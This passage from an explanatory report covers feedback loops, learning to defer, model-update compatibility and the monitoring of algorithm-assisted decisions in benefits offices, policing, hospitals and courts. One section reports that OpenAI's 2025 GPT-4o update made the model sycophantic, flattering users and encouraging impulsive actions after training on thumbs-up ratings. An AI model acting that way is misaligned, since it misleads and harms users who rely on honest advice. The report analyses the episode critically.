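| Second office | 68 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

An initial difference of 4 points grows to 40. A model that got exactly 70 right would stay there, but the slightest change would send it towards 50 or 90.

Neither office could tell which way it was heading by testing each model against its caseworkers' decisions, since a model that copies those decisions always gets a perfect score.

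Sühr and colleagues proved that performance never falls from one model version to the next if people never make the model's results worse, and never rises if people never improve them. In both cases, performance eventually stabilizes. The main proofs assume that each new model copies people's decisions perfectly. If it captures only part of their improvement, performance may settle at a lower level.

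### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues needed a task with known answers to estimate such a curve, so they chose knapsack problems. In each problem, a person sees 18 items with different weights and values and tries to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. Participants had three minutes for each of ten problems. Of the 1,408 people who completed the study, the researchers analysed 1,289, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. They scored each solution as a percentage of the highest possible value.

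Bonuses had no detectable effect on the performance of participants without advice. They averaged 89.7% with no bonus, and between 88.6% and 90% with bonuses of 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above 70%. The researchers did not vary the bonus for people who received advice. Average pay was already above the minimum wage, so different payments might have had more effect.

Other participants saw recommendations from one of six models, whose own solutions averaged between 72% and 92%. People with the weakest model scored 89.4%, compared with 90.9% for people without advice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.147). People with the best model scored 92.6%. A 20-point gain in the model's performance improved people's results by only about 3 points.

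People improved on the weaker models, for which the curve was above the diagonal. When the model achieved 92% of the maximum value, people improved on it by an estimated 0.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.46). Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that with repeated retraining, performance would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

The researchers inferred this path without running it. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, because training them on people's decisions would have required a new round of the experiment for each model. People might respond differently to a model that had learned human mistakes, which could be harder to notice.

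The estimate of 92% is also uncertain because the researchers tested no better model, so they never saw the curve cross the diagonal. When they counted only perfect solutions, people improved significantly on all six models, and there was no stable point in the range they tested. Even if 92% is correct, it is only about one point better than people managed alone.

The screen showed participants the value of their own solution and the value of the model's, but they sometimes submitted the worse one. If they had always submitted the better one, the curve and its stable point would have been higher.

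### Police patrols and crime records

Police are more likely to record crimes in places they patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated how PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, might have directed police looking for drug crimes in Oakland, California. They ran its published algorithm on police records and noted which areas it would have targeted on each day of 2011.

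The records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

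That result reflects bias in the original records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crimes in any area the algorithm targeted, and added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted more and more strongly that most crime was in the targeted areas.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the feedback result does not require accurate estimates of drug use, and that the algorithm would make even representative records unrepresentative. The reply is sound, but the result depends on the assumed 20%. The simulation also leaves out deterrence, which could make the prediction self-defeating if patrols prevented enough crime.

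Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can run away even if officers record every crime they see. The paper models crime records as balls in an urn, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

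Suppose the urn contains 6 red and 4 black balls, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area. One round works like this:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the officer goes there | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of finding a crime there | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of adding a ball | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that a second draw gives the other colour | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of adding a ball with the correction | 2.4% | 2.4% |

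Without the correction, area A is 50% more likely than the other area to gain a record, although both have the same amount of crime. The correction is to draw a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and to add the new record only if the two balls have different colours. This discards more records from the area that gets more patrols, which exactly cancels its advantage.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls in the uncorrected urn is a random value whose distribution depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. The share is therefore not a reliable sign that the areas are equal. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, area B's share will eventually approach 100%.

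However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. With rates this close, area B's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of its records to area A's to double. If each area started with 50 records, area B would have about 100,000 by the time it had twice as many as area A.

Larger differences have faster effects. In 1,000-day simulations based on Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. One area had an estimated 57% of the pair's crime but ended up with all the patrols.

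Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. If reported crimes and crimes found by officers count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area 60% of the patrols in the long run, which is much closer to 57% than to 100%. This calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas, but Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area.

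A benefits office could use a version of the correction that keeps every record. If staff closely check one in ten files of a certain kind, each error they find could count ten times in the training data. This works only if the office knows each file's chance of being checked, and that chance is never zero.

### Hospital models that affect one another

Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of prediction models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios.

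| What the hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm. HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers measured these losses with the models set to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome. To keep catching 90%, a retrained model has to raise more false alarms.

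The first scenario is the familiar problem of treatment hiding risk. In the second, which Vaid calls a "model-eat-model world", one model damages the data for another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that sepsis can be fatal, so a model that helps doctors prevent it also prevents some deaths. A mortality model built later will learn from patients who survived because of the sepsis model.

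The patients in this study were real, but the researchers simulated how the models affected their care. The wide ranges suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the circumstances. The first scenario included only one retraining, so it cannot show whether performance would keep getting worse or level off.

Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that predictive models need regular maintenance and an understanding of their context, not that they are unreliable. The simulation suggests that this maintenance has to cover all the models a hospital uses, because a team that examined only its own mortality model could easily miss the effect of another team's model.

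### Fairness constraints that can do harm

Developers sometimes add a fairness constraint to a model to protect a disadvantaged group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what happens to that group after the model's decisions take effect. Their main example is how a bank's lending affects borrowers' credit scores.

Suppose repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. A disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. On average, a loan raises the scores of the first 20 by 35 points and the next 30 by 5 points, and lowers the scores of the other 50 by 40 points. The bank earns $1 from each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it profits only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. It always lends first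 to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable for the bank) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3.5 |

A rule might require the bank to lend to the same share of every group. If the disadvantaged group is much smaller than the other, the bank will lose less money by lending to more people in the small group than by changing how it treats the large one. If it lends to 50% of the large group, the rule helps the disadvantaged group. At 60%, the disadvantaged group's scores still rise, but by less than they would have without the rule. At 80%, they fall, because the bank gives many people loans they cannot repay.

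Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal lending rates across groups can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Requiring equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in each group, can have the same effects, and neither rule is always better. Equal true positive rates can even lead the bank to make fewer loans to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

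By contrast, a bank that only maximises profit cannot lower the group's average score in their model. This result depends on the assumption that any loan profitable for the bank also improves the borrower's expected score. The assumption would not hold for a lender that made money from people who fell into debt.

The results are weaker evidence against fairness constraints when the bank's predictions are wrong. If the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it will make too few loans to them, and a constraint is more likely to help. Biased or missing records can easily cause such underestimates. The main model also assumes that being refused a loan does not affect a person's score, so it leaves out much of the harm that fairness constraints are meant to prevent.

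Liu and colleagues tested their theory on American credit score data from 2003, and the results agreed with it. They calculated how scores would change after a single round of decisions, but did not observe borrowers under different rules. If a bank then retrained its model, the changed scores would be among the new model's inputs, so a fall in scores in one round could lead to fewer loans in the next.

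They suggest instead choosing the lending policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 50% of the group if it could afford to. A bank would need to predict accurately how loans affect borrowers, and past records may not contain enough information for that.

### Evidence from real users

Google Flu Trends, discussed earlier, may be a real example of a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac write that many people attribute its overestimates to changes in Google's recommendations, which began suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. The system then counted the extra searches as signs of more illness.

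*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI made people more biased, and significantly more so than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and partly to how people perceive AI. If the same thing happened in an office that trained its models on staff decisions, each new version could start from more biased data than the last. But the experiments concerned perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and professionals who know their cases well may be harder to influence.

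People's reactions may also change if they think a model is learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a study in which researchers told some participants that a system for finding faces in images would update from their feedback after each of three rounds. The study mainly measured trust and perceived accuracy, which could affect how closely people follow the next version but do not show whether retraining improves it.

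Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever an agency uses it. But a caseworker with three years' experience of a model may respond to it quite differently from one who started last week, so *b* and the curve that Sühr and colleagues describe can both change over time. A stable point may then move before retraining reaches it.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses a case in which people do learn. An algorithm chooses which information a doctor will consider, such as particular test results, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. The most informative test may lead to worse diagnoses at first, because the doctor does not yet know how much weight to give it. The more the algorithm's designers value future accuracy, the more often it should choose informative tests, even if this causes some early mistakes. An algorithm that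 teaches doctors less could therefore score better in an evaluation during the first few months.

A model's existing users may also be a poor guide to how other people will respond. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how well a model can generalise when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users' behaviour confirms the predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. They also found a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrated their results with data on assigning people to job training. For example, a job centre that sends everyone at high predicted risk of unemployment on a course may help many of them, but it will not learn how they would have managed without the course.

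## Training and updating a model for the result of the whole team

Developers normally train a model to make as few errors of its own as possible. A benefits office cares more about the errors that remain after caseworkers have responded to the model's advice, and about how much of their time the work takes. Joint optimisation, the idea of choosing social and technical arrangements together, suggests training the model for that result. The two objectives are:

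model's own error = average of ℓ(*Y*, *f*(*X*))

error of the final decision = average of ℓ(*Y*, *D*)

As before, *Y* is the truth, *f*(*X*) the model's prediction, *D* the person's decision and ℓ the loss. The second objective is harder to use because the developer must measure or assume how *D* depends on *f*(*X*).

### Why the most accurate model may not be the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a simple team in which a person either accepts the model's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving a case alone costs another λ points in effort. If the person solves cases correctly with probability *a*, it pays to accept the recommendation whenever the model's confidence is at least

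*a* − λ ÷ (1 + β)

With a perfect caseworker (*a* = 1), β = 1 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is 75%. Below it, the caseworker discards the model's answer, so whether that answer is right doesn't affect the team's result. A developer can accept lower accuracy on those files if the model becomes reliably confident about more of the others. The invented figures below compare two models on the same 100 files.

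| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Files above 75% confidence | 50, of which 48 right | 70, of which 67 right |
| Files below 75% confidence | 50, of which 37 right | 30, of which 16 right |
| Model's accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| Points from files the caseworker accepts | 48 − 2 = 46 | 67 − 3 = 64 |
| Points from files the caseworker solves | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
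| Team's total | 71 | 79 |

The team scores higher with the less accurate model because the caseworker has 20 fewer files to solve. But that model also leads to three wrong decisions instead of two, so the result depends on β, the penalty for a mistake. If β were 10, the team would score 53 points with the more accurate model and 52 with the less accurate one. An applicant who might lose a month's food money would probably choose a higher β than a manager with a backlog.

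Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets and four real ones, on credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained two types of model on each, first for accuracy and then for the team's expected score. The second method raised the expected score in six of the eight comparisons on real data. But the expected score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. When the researchers instead counted points for whether decisions were right or wrong, the team's score fell in all eight.

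In one of the credit datasets, the retrained model was never confident, so the simulated person solved every case alone, without advice that had been helping. This raised the expected score slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.50, but the score based on actual decisions fell from about 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers found a similar mismatch when they searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified data, so the training procedure was not the only cause.

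The study therefore makes a convincing case that the most accurate model may not produce the best team performance, but its training method is not a dependable way to improve a team. The study also tested only simulated users, who were rational and equally good at every case. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, often overrode an AI that was more accurate than they were.

### Learning to defer

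In that team, the person decides when to ignore the model. A method called learning to defer gives this choice to the model, which either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. For the cases it keeps, the model is no longer decision support, because nobody reviews its answer.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training such a model on the loss of the whole system. For each case, the loss is

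(1 − *s*) × ℓ(*Y*, model's prediction) + *s* × ℓ(*Y*, person's decision)

where *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it does not. Only the loss of whoever decides the case counts. Developers can add a small charge for each case passed on, since people's time is limited. An older method, rejection learning, uses only a fixed charge and ignores how well the person would do. A model trained that way passes on cases it finds difficult, even if the person finds them harder still.

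Suppose an office receives 100 files of each of three kinds, and its rejection rule sends a kind of file to staff if the model gets less than 80% of that kind right.

| Kind of applicant | Model alone | Caseworker alone | Rejection learning | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 95 | 90 | Model: 95 | Model: 95 |
| Irregular shifts | 70 | 85 | Caseworker: 85 | Caseworker: 85 |
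| Self-employed | 65 | 55 | Caseworker: 55 | Model: 65 |
| Correct decisions out of 300 | 230 | 230 | 235 | 245 |

The model's predictions are least certain for self-employed applicants, but caseworkers judge them even less accurately than the model does, so learning to defer leaves those files with the model.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on data about reoffending and patients' health. They had no suitable records of human decisions, so they trained separate classifiers to simulate the decision-maker and gave these classifiers information that the model lacked. In one test, they made the simulated decision-maker unreliable for some people by reversing 30% of its decisions about them. The deferring model learned to send it fewer of those cases and more of the others. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary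 classifier alone, even though this decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

The method needs both the person's decision and the correct decision for each training case, and a benefits office often doesn't know the correct one. If the developer used caseworkers' decisions as the labels instead, the model could get a perfect score by handing every file to a caseworker, unless the developer penalized it for doing so.

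### When the person does not stay the same

People's accuracy can change within a single morning, although Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was about 83% at the start of the morning but only about 72% towards noon. A model trained on the radiologists' early results would therefore pass them too many scans later.

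Mou and colleagues give the model a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct. In simulations with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, this worked better than standard learning to defer. The model can use the record only if someone checks the expert's answers. The researchers also tested late and missing feedback, but a benefits office may wait months for an appeal to reveal that a refusal was wrong.

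Deferral can change how well people decide. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three standard methods deferred rare kinds of case to people disproportionately often. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred 38% to 48% of the scans in that class.

The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw a balanced mixture and others mostly one kind. Those with a very unbalanced mixture were less accurate on the kind they saw most, whichever kind it was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt correct answers, as students may do when the answer to several test questions in a row is "B". That explanation comes from exploratory analysis,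 and caseworkers who know their job may be less prone to such doubt than people sorting galaxies. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that a person is equally accurate whichever cases the model passes on.

Because this kind of training uses a fixed picture of the person, it finds the best model for the current work practice, which also limits how far it can achieve joint optimisation. In the earlier example, the tool that marks a doubtful entry helped only when caseworkers also began phoning applicants about it. A developer who trained on data from the old practice would reject the tool, because those data contain no such calls. Someone has to try the new practice before a training objective can account for it.

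### Passing on some groups more often

A model is often less certain about groups with few or incomplete records, so it may pass more of their cases to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related arrangement called selective abstention, in which a person makes every decision but sees the model's prediction only when the model is sufficiently certain. This creates two tracks, one with AI assistance and one without. If the track without assistance contains more people from one group, they may wait longer, and their outcomes may depend more on which official handles their case.

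Whether it also leads to more wrong decisions depends on how well people decide the cases they receive. Suppose a deferring model receives 1,000 correct applications from each of two groups. It passes 100 from group A and 300 from group B to people, and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's wrong refusals | 45 of 900 | 35 of 700 |
| Total if caseworkers wrongly refuse 15% | 45 + 15 = 60 | 35 + 45 = 80 |
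| Total if caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% | 45 + 2 = 47 | 35 + 6 = 41 |

Because the model passes on more of group B's applications, group B does worse when caseworkers are careless and better when they are careful. Madras and colleagues let their model pass on different shares of each group's cases to counteract a biased decision-maker and improve fairness. An office that required the model to pass on the same share of each group's cases could not do this.

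Sargeant and colleagues doubt that unaided people are generally the safer choice, because officials in lending and criminal justice cannot predict the future any better than the model can. They prefer *selective friction*, in which the official always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks it if it is uncertain. They argue that this is easier to justify under British equality law because it keeps everyone in the same process. But they acknowledge that officials may misread the flag or use it as a reason to follow their own prejudices. Their legal analysis does not measure what officials would do.

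A model's uncertainty can be similar across some groups and differ across others. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that assess students' knowledge withheld a prediction in about 20% of cases. The share was between 19% and 22% for every gender group, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students face harder mathematics. An office can easily count how often its model withholds a prediction for each group, but it also needs to know what happens to those cases afterwards.

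### How well people and AI do together

Most studies of people working with AI have given them an ordinary model, rather than one trained for the team's result, and measured how well they did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance as *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

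People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly harsh, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour one raised by chance.

| Comparison with the better of person and AI alone | *g* |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
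| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing or making images | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but results were significantly better for creation tasks than for decision tasks. The last two rows matter more for decision support. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

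In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small average gain, but it was far too uncertain to show that dividing the work helps. The poor overall average is therefore much stronger evidence about one common way of organising the work than about what a redesigned process could achieve.

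The experiments also predate most of today's generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, all involving generative AI, and they will keep adding more. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

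Better models have not removed the shortfall, although it is unclear whether it has grown. The confidence intervals from the two analyses overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the newer figure to −0.20. This comparison requires experiments that tested the AI alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results come from such experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than current ones. If AI keeps improving faster than people learn when to trust it, the shortfall could widen even while people with AI make fewer mistakes.

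Dividing the work looks more promising in the newer data, where experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results by both standards. These experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. It fits the idea behind learning to defer, that a team should give each case or subtask to the person or the AI, whichever is better at it.

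An office should be cautious about concluding from either analysis that the AI should decide alone. The experiments score performance on measures such as accuracy or speed, but an office may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge. In that case, the comparison with people alone is more relevant.

### When a better model makes the team worse

People who use a model for months learn where they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that the software is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor may accept wrong advice about them.

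Their *compatibility score* measures how much of the old model's reliability survives:

compatibility score = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In the invented example below, a caseworker knows which 80 of 100 files the old model gets right, accepts its advice on those, and handles the other 20 correctly without it. The office then installs one of two updates, and the caseworker's habits stay the same.

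| | Old model | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the model gets right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Of the 80 trusted files, number right | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Compatibility score | – | 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9 | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 92 | 100 |

The incompatible update corrects 13 old errors, but these are in files that the caseworker was already solving without the model. Its 8 new errors are in files that the caseworker no longer checks. As a result, 8 more final decisions are wrong even though the model gets 5 more files right. If the caseworker later learns the new pattern, all 100 decisions can be right again, and the caseworker will have to solve only 15 files by hand. Until then, the wrong decisions will continue, which may be for a long time in an office that rarely finds out about its mistakes.

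Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the computer work out the right answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

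After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players. When the update introduced no new errors, players earned more. When it made Marvin fail on objects where it had been reliable, players did worse than those who received no update, until they learned the new pattern. The game was built to isolate this effect. Players had no knowledge of their own to check the advice against, whereas an experienced caseworker does and might notice new errors sooner. But players also learned the result of each decision at once, which caseworkers seldom do.

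Ordinary retraining does not protect against new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. Performance improved every time, but the new models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old ones had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Few offices would start with only 200 examples, so most real updates are probably less disruptive.

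They propose adding a penalty to the training loss for cases that the old model got right:

new loss = ℓ + *w* × ℓ if the old model was right, and ℓ otherwise

With *w* = 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. In their tests, a moderate penalty often made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, while very high compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried rewarding the new model for imitating the old one, but this made it more likely to repeat the old model's mistakes too.

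Even when the compatibility score is good, the new errors can be concentrated in one group. All 8 new errors in the example could concern shift workers, so an office should calculate the score for each group. The office also needs accurate labels. If its records count a wrongful refusal as correct, training will penalize the new model for correcting it.

Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term *negative flip* for a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The rate of negative flips among the old version's correct answers is 1 minus the compatibility score, or 10% in the example. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found such losses when newer language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, even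 where overall agreement with human judges improved. Small updates within one generation could be more stable than a change of generation.

Users may also have to relearn how to write prompts. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), when OpenAI replaced its language model GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. An agency that rents a model from a vendor could face such a change without retraining anything itself.

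### User approval and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training a model on whether users like its answers may not serve the whole team. For example, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

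OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores used to make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, since users may approve of an answer that praises a bad plan.

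The company had considered each change beneficial on its own, but thinks the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Testing them separately could not show how they would interact. Separate tests of the new tool and the new work practice misled the manager in the earlier example for the same reason.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the favourable results over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

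The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well. An office would have a similar problem if it trained a drafting tool on caseworkers' ratings and then judged the tool by whether caseworkers liked it. Drafts that agreed with a caseworker's first impression might score highly in both training and evaluation, whether or not the rulings were correct.

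In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, though people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them or others. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

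OpenAI gave these explanations as an early assessment and did not publish figures showing how much the ratings contributed. The explanations fit the timing, but outsiders cannot tell whether the update would have been acceptable without the ratings. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare versions trained with and without them, and score those versions on something other than whether users liked the answers.

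## Monitoring and governing the whole decision process

A vendor can measure a model's accuracy before an office buys it, but its effects on caseworkers, records and later versions of the model appear only once the office is using it. These effects tend to be hard to see in ordinary case records, so the office has to collect some information it would not otherwise need.

| Measure | What it can detect | Main cost |
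|---|---|---|
| Store the advice shown, the model version and the decision in separate fields | Overrides, and changes in how often staff follow the model | Storage, and staff who may feel watched |
| Compare final decisions and outcomes by group | Disparities that arise after the model's flag | Collecting sensitive data |
| Investigate a small random sample, whatever the score | Errors that both the model and the staff miss | Staff time, and a burden on people nobody suspects |
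| Have a second person label some cases without seeing the model's answer | Model errors that staff have accepted | Paying for the same work twice |
| Keep a comparison group without the model | Whether the model changes decisions or outcomes | Some cases go without advice that might help |
| Introduce new versions in stages | New errors, and trouble adapting to them | Slower updates, and two versions to support |

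Logging takes fewer resources than the other measures, and most of them depend on it. But the office cannot tell from a log whether a caseworker who agreed with the model was influenced by it. To find out, the office could ask caseworkers to enter a first judgement on a sample of files before the score appears, and then count how often they change that judgement after seeing the score.

Logs also don't show whether a decision was right. When the manager in the earlier example replaced caseworkers' phone calls with a letter, wrongful refusals were recorded as confirmed errors. A second person who checked some of those refusals without seeing the flag or the first decision could have found that the applicants had declared their income correctly.

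A new version can first score live cases without showing the results to anyone. If the office knows the right answers, it can then count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. This test does not show how staff will respond, so a few caseworkers should use the new version before everyone does.

### How many random checks an office needs

Suppose a benefits office wants to know what share of one group's applications contain an error. It expects about 20% and wants an estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of files it must check is

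*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the expected share, *m* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. This gives 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05² = 246, or about 250 files.

Two groups would need about 500 files. An office that can closely check 300 files a month could spread these over a year at 42 a month, or 14% of its capacity. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require four times as many checks. Comparing groups is also harder than measuring each one. If each estimate has a margin of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7, so an apparent gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

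An office that already investigates every flagged file can save effort by sampling only the others. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the model left 760 people in each group unflagged. Of those 760, 40 needed investigation, but the office's usual records would show none of them. A random sample of 250 of the 760 would include about 13 of the 40. Multiplying that by 760 ÷ 250 gives the correct total of about 40, though with a sample this size the estimate could plausibly fall between 20 and 60.

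The investigators should not know a file's score or why they received it. If they search flagged files harder, the sample will reproduce the uneven checking it was supposed to measure.

### The ethics of random checks and withheld advice

Random checks burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect. The usual process does too when the model or a caseworker is wrong, but it may place most of the burden on one group, whereas random selection spreads it evenly. An office can make the checks lighter by starting with records it already holds and continuing to pay people while it investigates. It should correct any underpayments it finds as well as overpayments.

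Some decisions, such as whether a court jails or releases someone, are too serious to make at random, even to find out what a model is missing. The court can instead randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees the model's advice, because the judge still decides every case.

Withholding advice from a comparison group is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps. The group still gets the process that everyone had before. Once there is good evidence that a tool prevents deaths or wrongful refusals, withholding it is much harder to justify, so an agency should decide in advance what result would end the comparison. It could also introduce the tool in some offices before others, or compare two versions of it, as the American university did with its admissions scores.

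Consent is also a problem. Researchers may need to keep people from knowing whether the judge saw a score, because knowing could change how they behave. But people who don't know which group they are in cannot easily object to being in it.

### A trial of the decision process in Wisconsin

The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool mentioned earlier, is a good model for testing a decision process instead of a tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the defendant's scores and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail only if the number was even. In every case, the judge had the police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from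 the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

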